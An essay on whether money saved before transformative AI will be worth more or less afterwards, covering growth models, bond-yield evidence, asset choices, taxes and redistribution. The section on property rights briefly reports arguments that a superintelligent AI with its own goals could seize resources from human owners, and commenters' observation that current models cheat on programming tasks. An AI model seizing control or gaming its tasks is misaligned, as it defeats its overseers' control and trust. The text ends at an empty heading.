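# Whether money saved now will be worth more or less after transformative AI

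## What the question means and how the argument began

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The change that matters most to savers is that such AI would take over most paid human work. The transition is the period in which this happens. A dollar saved before the transition could be worth a great deal, very little or nothing to its owner afterwards. Economists, donors and people planning for retirement disagree about which.

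Labour means human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital means the things people have built that produce goods and services, such as factories, data centres and software, and also the money and shares that give a claim on them. Cash and a stake in a power station that feeds data centres are both capital, but their values might change very differently. The marginal value of money is the good that one extra dollar does, either for its owner or for a cause the owner supports.

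Informed people place the transition anywhere from a few years to a few decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work) before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it comes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

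People who say that "money won't matter" after AGI may mean that money will disappear, that owning things will bring less power than it does now, or that saving today is a bad plan. A person can hold any one of these views without the others.

According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, OpenAI warned investors that it is hard to predict what money will be for once AGI exists. The usual argument that money will survive comes from L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the essay that set off much of the present debate. Prices carry information between parties who trade, and even an extremely rich world has finite resources to divide, so something like money should survive unless a single AI system plans the whole economy.

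Whether capital gains power over labour is a question of who receives the income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, may rise greatly, and that people with little savings may be unable to support themselves, which seems a reason to save. Elon Musk, however, told a podcast audience not to bother saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots will end scarcity, as Fortune (2026) reported. His advice is sound only if the abundance reaches people who own nothing. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Rudolf's essay, conceded that money might well survive AGI but still thought that saving for that day was a bad strategy.

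### A test for a saved dollar

Whether saving is a good plan depends on how fast savings grow, whether the owner ever gets to use them, and how much good a dollar does at that point. Written as a product:

value of a saved dollar = R × s × (marginal value of a dollar then ÷ marginal value of a dollar now)

R is the factor by which the savings grow after inflation. If a dollar becomes ten dollars of today's purchasing power, R is 10. The factor s is the chance that the owner is alive and that whoever then holds power honours the claim. A result above 1 favours saving over spending now.

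The last factor needs an assumption about how well-being rises with consumption. A standard one is logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses it in an economic model discussed below. Under this assumption the marginal value of a dollar is proportional to one divided by consumption, so a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much from the next dollar. Take R = 10 and s = 0.5:

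| What happens to the saver | Consumption afterwards | Marginal value, then ÷ now | Value of a saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fully in an AI boom | 20 times as high | 1/20 | 0.25 |
| Lives only on savings, before and after | 10 times as high | 1/10 | 0.5 |
| Break-even case | 5 times as high | 1/5 | 1 |
| Loses all wages | half as high | 2 | 10 |

The same tenfold return makes saving a poor choice in the first row and an excellent one in the last. In the second row, savings grow tenfold but so does consumption, so each dollar does a tenth as much good. The return cancels out, leaving only s. Whether to save therefore depends much more on what else the saver will have to live on than on the return alone.

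Nobody knows which row they will end up in, so the right approach is to average the results, weighted by the chance of each. If only the first and last rows are possible, a chance of about 8% of losing all wages is enough to bring the average up to 1, and saving then works as insurance against that loss. But s may differ between futures. If most people lose their wages, small owners may also be unable to enforce their claims. If s were 0.05 instead of 0.5 in that world, the value in the last row would drop from 10 to 1.

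When someone saves in order to give, the ratio hardly depends on their own consumption. It compares what an extra dollar does for the cause at the two dates, and it can fall to zero if the problem has been solved or become hopeless by the later date.

### L Rudolf L's argument

Rudolf published the essay on 28 December 2024. It assumes that AI does the vast majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, leaving human work on those tasks with almost no market value.

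The argument begins with the difficulty of buying talent with money today. A rich buyer who lacks a skill has trouble judging who has it. Very able people are scarce, and the best often care more about their work than their salary. Samuel Langley had generous funding to build a flying machine but lost to the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop. Rudolf's modern example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin. Bezos had $4.7 billion when it began in 2000, but it still lost to SpaceX, which Rudolf calls "comparatively money-poor".

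One commenter rejects that example, writing that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin. Later figures give the commenter some support. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Bezos' Blue Origin is raising outside capital for the first time*, reports that the US government has paid SpaceX about $15.7 billion for contract work since 2008, and Blue Origin $2.9 billion. These sums leave out the money Bezos put into Blue Origin by selling Amazon shares, so they don't show which company was richer in a given year. SpaceX also reached orbit in 2008, well before Blue Origin, and some of the government's money may have been a reward for talent. Still, the case is too unclear to be strong evidence. Better support for Rudolf's claim is that investors ordinarily pay very high prices for stakes in companies that consist of a few gifted people.

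AI workers would remove the difficulty of finding and hiring talented researchers. Once one AI system does outstanding research, anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of it instead of searching for a rare person. Competition between copies would push down the price of their work. The AI also wouldn't need to believe in a project to work on it, because developers build it to work for whoever pays, within the limits of its safety training.

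The same change takes away most people's bargaining power. They lose their wages and, more important in Rudolf's view, their influence over governments. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers and a prosperous middle class, and has had to worry about strikes. A state whose economy and army run on AI doesn't need those people or have to worry about their strikes. Rudolf also expects AI to make it harder for people without money to rise in the world by any route, such as founding companies, doing science or entering politics, though politics may be affected least. For example, an investment fund could directly fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for human founders.

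Governments might still redistribute wealth, but Rudolf doubts that they would do so on a large scale. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, in which the big reductions came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. A universal basic income could end poverty without changing who owns the data centres. Rudolf's inference from Scheidel's history is open to doubt, because all of the cases come from economies that ran on human work. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that voters who now tolerate great fortunes for the sake of growth may be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He calls government intervention "pretty likely".

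If there is no redistribution and nobody can work their way up, the capital people hold at the start of the transition fixes their position afterwards. According to Alexander's summary of the essay, everyone will have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same rate of return, which will keep relative wealth where it was. Equal returns would be new. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, cites Thomas Piketty's work on inequality to show that large American university endowments earned higher returns than small ones from 1980 to 2010. Rudolf's best case is a society like a much richer and more unequal Norway, in which nobody's standing changes.

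Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar argument in an earlier post on machine intelligence and capital. He argued that wealth has not stayed in the same hands for a thousand years because the most important resource is people, whom no owner can fully control or pass on. Machines that replace people, in his view, could make the distribution of influence last.

### From more results to more influence

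If money comes to buy far more, people with savings won't necessarily have far more influence, because everyone else's money will buy more too. Someone who wants a cure for a disease gains in full when a dollar buys a thousand times as much research. But people who want a say in how society is run, or a particular piece of land, are bidding against other owners, so only their share of total wealth counts.

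Maresca's model allows a rough estimate of how much influence a share of capital could gain. Before the transition, capital earns 36% of all income and workers earn the rest. Afterwards AI does the work, and in the main version of the model its earnings go to households in proportion to their wealth. A household with a millionth of all capital therefore receives from it 0.36 millionths of all income before the transition and one millionth afterwards. If influence is proportional to income, the influence that comes with a given share of capital rises about 2.8-fold, and even a thousandfold increase in productivity would not raise it further.

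But the household also loses its wages. Suppose a family earns a millionth of all wages and owns a tenth of a millionth of all capital, roughly like someone with a decent job and modest savings. Its share of total income falls by about 85%. So capital can matter more than ever while most people who own a little of it end up with a smaller share of total income.

Saving more would help such a family only if others did not do the same, and in Maresca's model every household does. Each saves more to secure a larger share of the AI's future earnings, but these efforts cancel out, so everyone ends up with the same relative wealth as before and consumes less in the meantime. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. But the result depends on all households expecting transformative AI, and Maresca concedes that the average household probably does not. Until it does, people who expect the transition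 can still gain wealth relative to the rest. The model also assumes that the wealthy will capture more of what AI earns, whether through markets or politics.

Two objections in the comments on Rudolf's essay bear on whether the largest fortunes would keep winning. One commenter argued that big companies do not reliably beat upstarts even now, citing Google, which had every advantage on paper but at the time trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Rudolf replied that large firms lose mainly because they hire badly and hold good people back with bureaucracy, and that AI staff would fix both problems. A large firm could then watch for any start-up that made money from software and copy its product at once. This reply is plausible for software, where engineering is the scarce input. It is a weaker answer to the second commenter, who expects value to move to whatever remains scarce once intelligence is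 cheap. On that view, which assets people own would matter more than how much they own, and the ranking of who is richest could change considerably.

### What Rudolf meant the essay to say

Many readers took the essay as financial advice. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* lists it among the articles that inspired the "permanent underclass" meme, the idea that people have a few years left to get rich before class positions become fixed. Rudolf had tried to prevent this. The original essay says its author would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it.

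In the comments, Rudolf went further, agreeing with Kokotajlo that saving to spend after AGI is probably a bad strategy, "though not obvious", and admitting that opening with the phrase about money not mattering had been misleading. In a later review of the post, Rudolf said its real subjects were power and ambition, and the danger of a society in which nobody can challenge those at the top. Rudolf also told readers not to spend what may be the most consequential years in history accumulating personal capital.

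Rudolf thinks savings will still have some use. Rudolf accepts in the essay that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, and a comment explains that this is because most people's largest asset is their own labour, whose value looks likely to collapse. Rudolf recommends that people who are not working on AI build up resources that are useful in many different futures, and ranks social connections above money, because they would still help in a world where political favour decided who got what. Rudolf leaves the matter more open for philanthropic foundations, which might have reason to hold some money back until it buys more, but would have to weigh that against the greater influence they can have on AI by spending early.

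## How much savings would grow, and what interest rates show

The return on savings comes from what an extra machine or building adds to output, which today depends heavily on having people to use it. In Trammell and Patel's example, a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As savers build up more capital per worker, each new unit adds less to output, so its owner earns less on it. Meanwhile, wages rise because an hour of work produces more with better equipment.

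In a common textbook formula, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The return on capital, meaning the output that one more unit adds, is then (1/3) × (L/K)^(2/3). If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, the return falls to 63% of what it was. Capital owners as a group still earn 26% more, and since output also rises by 26%, their share of it stays at one third. Trammell and Patel think that in the real economy the return falls faster than this, so that accumulating capital eventually lowers the total income of its owners. They compare it to a desert where the owners of the oases dig so many wells that water becomes almost free.

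If machines can do all the work, the formula becomes output = A × K, where K is the amount of capital and A is what a unit of it produces in a year. Doubling capital now doubles output, and the return stays at A however much capital accumulates. The owner keeps A minus wear and obsolescence, which are large for AI hardware. Graphics chips lose about 30% of their value a year. Better technology raises the growth rate itself. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in such an economy to be many times higher than 5%, and the capital share to rise towards 1. Land and minerals could eventually slow growth, but they earn only about 5% of world income now.

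### Is labour still the bottleneck?

So far, labour seems to be the scarce input in production. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which Trammell and Patel cite, found that capital is a poor substitute for labour in the US economy. Inventors work mostly on saving labour, which would make little sense if labour were not scarce. If capital could already expand production without workers, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for a long time.

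Haver Analytics, a data company, reports that labour's share of US income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but it finds no further fall from AI as of early 2026. The change that Trammell and Patel forecast has therefore not appeared so far, and it depends on automation being nearly complete. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), capital's share of income goes to 100% once AI can completely replace human thinking. If some human thinking remains essential, AI raises output but has only a limited effect on how income is split between labour and capital.

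Labour might also stay scarce if buyers prefer human work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" as automated goods get cheap. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas defined this as the goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value. The precedent is farming, which, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the argument, employed 40% of American workers around 1900 and employs under 2% now. People spent their extra income on things other than food, and jobs moved to the industries that supplied them.

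Whether this would hold the capital share down depends on how buyers respond to price. Suppose the machine-made version of a service becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to the human version. If people respond by buying ten times as much of it relative to the human version, relative spending on machines falls to a tenth and labour's share rises. If they buy ten thousand times as much, relative spending on machines rises a hundredfold and labour's share almost vanishes. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on something like the larger response. For that, each job must have a machine alternative that buyers regard as a fairly close substitute, but not every job has to disappear.

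The farming example only partly supports Imas, because people who left the farms found work that machines could not yet do. After full automation, only a preference for people would protect a job. That preference is probably strong for nurses and priests, and weak for people who draft insurance contracts. But according to Fortune (2026), the Yale paper *We Won't Be Missed* argues that average wages could be higher after AGI even as labour's relative role shrinks. People who still earn a good wage would have less need of savings.

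### Who would own most of it

Falling returns have so far limited how far large fortunes can pull away. Without that limit, small differences between investors compound. If one investor earns 25% a year and another 20%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's grows 3.4-fold in 30 years. Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with those who start richest, save most, bind their heirs to do the same, and take the right amount of risk. The wealthiest 1% of Americans already hold 54% of the public shares that US households own, and the poorest half hold 1%.

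When Trammell and Patel refer to the right amount of risk, they mean roughly the amount set by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Take a repeated bet that doubles the stake with a 60% chance and loses it with a 40% chance. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but almost every bettor is soon ruined. The Kelly rule is to stake 20% of current wealth each time, and over enough bets this will almost certainly leave the bettor with more than any other fixed fraction would. Trammell and Patel advise people who start far behind to take more risk than that, arguing that nothing else could let them catch up, though they add that most who try "will probably go bust". Their advice is meant for someone who wants a large share of the world's wealth, and would be poor advice for someone who wants to be sure of a decent old age.

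### The interest-rate rule

High returns don't necessarily make it worth saving more. Consider someone who can lend a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. The cost of lending is what the dollar would do for the lender today. The benefit is 1 + r dollars next year, which count for less if the lender is impatient, might be dead, or will be richer by then. Lending an extra dollar is just worthwhile when the interest makes up for all of these:

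r ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly the marginal value of money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, as under logarithmic utility, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about 1%. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add 10 percentage points to either rate, because people who may not live to be repaid want more interest to lend.

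In a fully automated economy, the causation partly runs the other way. Technology sets the return on capital, and people save and invest until consumption grows fast enough to match it. Either way, when returns are high, later dollars are less valuable. At 31% a year, compounded continuously, a dollar becomes about 22 dollars in ten years. Average consumption rises about 20-fold over the same period, so each of those dollars does a twentieth as much good. The saver comes out about 10% ahead, which is just enough to make up for preferring consumption now to consumption ten years later.

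An average person therefore gains nothing from saving more than they already do, however high the return. People who differ from the average do gain, for example because they expect to lose their wages while others prosper, or because they care more about the future. Investors can also gain if they see the transition coming before others do and buy assets at prices that don't yet reflect it.

### What bond yields say about investors' expectations

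In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the rule to test whether investors expected transformative AI soon. Fast growth and extinction would both push real interest rates up, so investors who expected either one soon would demand high yields on long-term bonds. But 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of minus 2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

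The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), added evidence that expected growth raises real rates, using inflation forecasts from 89 countries and responses to news about valuable patents. The 2023 post had claimed that every mainstream model gives this result. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), a June 2026 version of the paper qualifies that claim. It acknowledges that uncertainty about future consumption can lower rates by making people save more as a precaution, and its appendix lists models in which faster expected growth leaves yields unchanged or lowers them.

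Halperin still thinks the basic test works. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, he gave the 30-year US real yield as 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what a confident forecast of 30% growth would imply.

The 30-year yield would rise only modestly, though, even if investors thought a transition was fairly likely. Suppose ordinary growth would make the yield 3%, and investors see a 50% chance of a transition within 30 years that makes an extra dollar worthless to them, through abundance or extinction. A bond that pays out in 30 years would lose half its value, but spread over 30 years, that loss adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the yield. The same chance within ten years would add about 7 points to a ten-year yield. A 25% chance within 30 years would add only about one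 point to the 30-year yield, which other influences could easily hide. So yields near 3% are good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely in the next decade, but they reveal little about what investors expect after that.

Interest rates have risen since 2022, and Halperin suspects that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres is already pushing them up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, looked for an effect of AI news on the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around AI news, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the overall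 rise, and the rest remains unexplained.

Andrews and Farboodi also found that US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They compared the yield changes around these dates with those around 5,000 sets of randomly drawn dates. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for windows of 30.

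They then sorted the releases by what happened to forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Around 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved closer and yields fell markedly. Around the other 13, it moved further away and yields did not change significantly. Taken at face value, the interest-rate rule would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth, or less chance of extinction or extreme abundance. With γ = 2, the 30 releases together would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That is hard to believe, and the paper discusses several other explanations.

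One explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. But the price of insurance against a US default should fall if investors think the debt has become safer, and Andrews and Farboodi found that it moved little. Another explanation is that AI enriches people who save most of their gains and put some of the money into safe bonds.

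Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts doubt on the pattern by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, alongside proprietary ones. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around proprietary releases and rose by about as much around open ones, for a net effect near zero. If AI progress itself lowered yields, they should have fallen around both kinds of release. Perhaps investors care about who will profit from a model, but the samples are small and the release dates may coincide with other news. For now, these studies give a saver little reason to bet on either direction.

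### Two models with opposite answers

Economic theory doesn't settle whether interest rates would rise or fall, either. Caleb Maresca has published one model in which the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates sharply and another in which it lowers them to nearly zero.

In Maresca's 2025 model, households compete for a larger share of AI's future earnings by building up wealth beforehand. This competition raises the model's one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

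The 2026 model divides people into those who own risky assets, such as shares, and workers who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets. In the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Workers who expect to lose their wages save as much as they can in safe assets, the only ones open to them, and their lending drives down the safe rate. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca sees the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities.

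The 2026 model better fits the fall in yields around proprietary releases. It also describes many households more closely, since 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022. In the model, people without shares save because they expect to lose their wages, but their savings earn almost nothing while the economy grows at 11%.

### Cash, bonds, shares and houses

The choice between these assets matters much more if both of Maresca's models are possible. Banknotes earn nothing in either model. Money in short-term safe loans, such as a money-market fund, earns the current interest rate, which would be very good in the 2025 model and useless in the 2026 one, but the owner can move the money quickly when conditions change.

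Long-term bonds can gain or lose much of their value when interest rates change. A 30-year inflation-protected bond that yields 2.75% and makes a single payment at the end would lose 87% of its price if the market yield jumped to 10% soon after purchase, and would more than double in price if the yield fell to zero. Holding the bond to the end secures the promised purchasing power unless the government defaults, but in a boom that sum could be tiny compared with everyone else's income.

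Shares give a claim on the profits of automation, but their prices could fall when expected growth rises. In a simple formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. Suppose the dividend is $3, impatience is 1%, γ is 2, and dividends grow as fast as consumption. Ignoring risk, growth of 2% means a required return of 5%, so the share costs 3 ÷ 0.03 = $100. If expected growth jumps to 10%, the required return rises to 21% and the price drops to 3 ÷ 0.11, or about $27, even though dividends will grow five times as fast. With γ = 1 the price doesn't change, and with γ below 1 it rises. An owner who lives on the dividends gains whatever γ is. An owner who has to sell soon after the drop loses badly, and an investor who expected the drop would have done better to hold cash and buy afterwards.

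That calculation assumes that existing companies keep their share of the economy, which they may not. The railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who owned the track, as Trammell and Patel note, and much of each year's growth comes from small new firms taking business from old ones. AI could also disappoint. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match their spending, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. And workers who want public AI shares as insurance against being displaced by AI may find them already expensive. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that investors bid them up as partial insurance of this kind because they can't buy stakes in the private companies that would gain most.

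Those private companies may offer the highest returns, but mainly to founders, early employees and large investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A small saver can get some exposure through a public company that owns part of a private one, such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Most people who bought a direct stake in a single start-up would lose money.

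An ordinary house is probably the weakest of these assets as a bet on AI, and it is the main one many people own. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and much of its price reflects the building or, in a city, closeness to other people and their jobs. The median US house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, which could hold solar panels. But a house lets its owner live rent-free, whatever happens to share prices. A fixed-rate mortgage also gains value for the borrower if interest rates soar, provided they still have the income to pay it.

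## Whether owners keep their wealth, and what it would buy them

Even a very high return is useless to someone who loses their savings or no longer needs them. In a reply to Rudolf's essay, Kokotajlo first suggests that the economy after AGI might not use money, because a central planner might allocate goods directly. If money survives, people may still lose their wealth. Humans could lose control of the AI systems. The people who control the AI could share wealth more equally, or favour whoever is on good terms with them, regardless of savings. A war over AGI, perhaps between the United States and China, could kill the saver. Even if savers keep all their money, Kokotajlo expects it to add little to their lives, because a small sum would satisfy most personal wants in so rich a world.

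In the earlier formula, s is the chance that the owner can use the savings. Risks to money and ownership lower s, and easily satisfied wants lower the marginal value of a dollar. If s is 0.3 and a later dollar does a twentieth as much good as one today, savings have to grow 67-fold to break even.

### Would property rights survive?

*On Owning Galaxies*, a 2026 essay, argues that owners probably would not keep their wealth. Property lasts only while someone with enough power enforces it. The Aztecs were rich in gold, but the Spanish had the stronger army and took it. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would have a similar advantage over all property owners. If it had goals of its own, it would have little reason to leave resources with people who might replace it with another AI. If it cared about humanity, it would still have no particular reason to preserve the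 division of wealth that existed when it took over, so savers could lose their advantage even if AI turns out well.

One proposal for protecting human owners is to let AIs own property too. In the AXRP podcast episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property would come to depend on property rights. Killing or robbing people would undermine a system that was very valuable to the AIs, and an AI might fear being the next victim. But AIs might respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as governments have often seized one group's property while protecting everyone else's. The proposal also has a drawback for human owners even if it works. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, warns that if AIs may own capital, those directed to seek the best returns will end up controlling all of it.

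Scott Alexander argued in the comments on *On Owning Galaxies* that today's governments and companies might stay in charge and keep using money if AI models keep following their written specifications as they become superintelligent, partly because nobody would have time to replace the system. AI companies train their models to follow these specifications, which roughly require them to serve users well and not break the law. A chief executive who wanted an AI loyal to one person would have to change the specification openly or conspire with the staff who do the training. Alexander doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman could manage the conspiracy, since members of earlier safety teams there criticised him, quit and founded competitors.

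Other commenters replied that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't fully absorbed their specifications. One noted that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key posts. A whole company might also go along with a plan that benefited it at everyone else's expense. One commenter put the probability that a superintelligent AI would ignore property rights at more than 90%.

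Alexander defends the survival of property only as one possible outcome among many. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs. Nobody has a good way to estimate s, but a saver who thinks it is close to 1 is more confident than the people who argue for continuity.

Small owners could also lose out without any change in the law. A company's largest shareholders might have another firm they own buy out the rest at a low price, or pay themselves large salaries instead of dividends. Laws protect minority shareholders against such tricks, but a company with far better AI than its small shareholders might find ways around those laws. Convincing fakes would make this worse, because owners who can't trust any statement or news report can't tell what they own or whether someone has cheated them. For now, small investors have some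 protection because big pension funds and asset managers, which can afford good lawyers and good AI, hold the same shares on the same terms. This is a reason to prefer widely held shares to unusual private deals.

### Taxes on capital

A government could also take part of people's wealth openly. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make redistribution easier in one way, because taxes would no longer discourage hard work or enterprise once machines provide both. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

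Collecting the tax would be harder, because capital could move abroad faster. Owners rarely move a factory, but they can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one. At 100%, it takes less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax would need international agreement, and that a country outside the agreement might attract so much capital that it outgrew the others combined. Governments could tax land and other natural resources, which can't be moved abroad, but this could raise no more than the 5%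 or so of world income that those resources earn.

Rudolf questioned whether people could still demand a share once the economy no longer needs them. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which many people may still have after their work is gone. This is a fragile basis for a welfare state, since a government with AI police might remove that ability too. But Trammell and Patel also think democracies can choose in advance to keep power widely shared.

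Redistribution would leave most small savers better off, but it would make their savings matter less. Suppose everyone lives on income from capital, and a household has a fifth of the average wealth. Without a tax, its income is 20% of the average. If the government takes 20% of all capital income and pays it out in equal shares, the household keeps 16% and receives 20%, for a total of 36% of the average. An extra dollar of savings earns a fifth less after tax. The household's income is also 1.8 times as high, so under logarithmic utility each extra dollar of income does only 56% as much good. Together, these effects cut the value of saving another dollar by more than half.

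### Would the losers be rich anyway?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued in January 2026 that well-off people in Silicon Valley should stop worrying about the "permanent underclass". He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything, and that ordinary people would be fine even if that happened. His example is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander reasons that if Amodei came to own whole galaxies, his donations would be enough to make other people rich.

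Many readers objected to the example, and Alexander restated the argument in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, someone with $25,000 in shares now would have $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could live as well as today if charity and government together passed on 1% of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

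These percentages are small enough to make the argument plausible, but it depends on the money reaching everyone. Rudolf expects states to have trouble extending a basic income to people who aren't their citizens, and most people live in countries with no leading AI company. Some things, such as land, also can't become 100 times as plentiful. A person whose income buys the same food and medicine as today might still be unable to afford a home near their family if richer people want the land.

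By Forbes's count, the 400 richest Americans in 2023 had given more than $250 billion to charity, less than 6% of their combined net worth. That is a small share for people who could never spend the rest, but it is well above the 1% that Alexander's argument requires. However, much of the money went to causes the donors chose, and very little of it gave anyone an income to live on.

It is harder to know whether the generosity would last. Critics of the argument point out that powerful people may also enjoy having others at their mercy, so some of the poor would have kind patrons and others cruel ones. People who live on grants couldn't strike, and a future government might cut payments to people whose opinions it disliked. Savings would help a little, because their owners wouldn't have to ask for money each year. But a government willing to stop someone's grant could also freeze their shares.

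Alexander agrees in *Open Thread 415* that rule by a few oligarchs is a serious danger, but he doesn't think a bigger fortune is much of a defence. He argues that people should avoid being very poor during the transition, but that going from six figures to eight would gain them little besides pride.

### What an extra dollar could still buy

In Kokotajlo's example, someone who saves half their income today may have to live in a cheap flat instead of a nice house, which is a real sacrifice. If that saving later lets them own a whole planet instead of half of one, they will hardly notice the difference, because half a planet would already satisfy their wants.

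Under logarithmic utility, losing half a planet would hurt its owner as much as losing half of an ordinary income would hurt anyone else. Kokotajlo's intuition requires the value of an extra dollar to fall faster than logarithmic utility implies as people get richer, which means a γ above 1 in the interest-rate rule. For the saver in the earlier table who lives only on savings, γ = 2 cuts the value of a saved dollar from 0.5 to 0.05.

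Longer life is the best candidate for something that even very rich people would want more money to buy. A commenter suggested to Kokotajlo that someone with twice the resources might be able to live twice as long. Kokotajlo agreed that owning a whole planet could then be worth almost twice as much as owning half of one, but only if later years are nearly as valuable as earlier ones and if lifespan depends on wealth rather than on a right guaranteed by the government.

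Another commenter expects people to buy changes to themselves, such as greater intelligence, more energy or a happier temperament. A billionaire today might give up everything for large improvements like these. There could also be a race, in which people who can afford the first upgrades use them to get further ahead. The commenter thinks money would matter most early on, while upgrades are still crude and expensive.

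In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, the economist Nicholas Decker makes a more general version of the argument. Growth gives people better and new products as well as more of what they already have. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI makes future goods good enough, a dollar could benefit its owner more later than now, even though the owner will be richer by then. People would then want to save more, which would push interest rates down. Low rates would therefore not prove that investors have dismissed AI, contrary to what Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had argued.

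A reply to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that new goods can raise the marginal value of money, but doubts that the effect is large enough to keep that value from falling as people get richer. In the past, new goods have slowed the fall but haven't reversed it. Most investors who expected an AI boom would probably still expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them, so low rates remain some evidence against a boom soon. Both sides agreed that longevity could be an exception, though the reply added that this depends on what longer life costs, and on how much more the second extra century costs than the first.

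For a small saver, the price of such goods matters as much as their quality. If a treatment that adds 50 years of life costs $100, or if governments provide it free, nobody needs savings to get it. If it costs $50 million, modest savings won't help. Saving helps only if the price is more than everyone can afford but within the saver's means. The price of medical technology could well fall into that range, but perhaps stay there for only a few years. A younger person could wait for it to fall further, while someone who is 85 might not live long enough.

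### Savings as insurance

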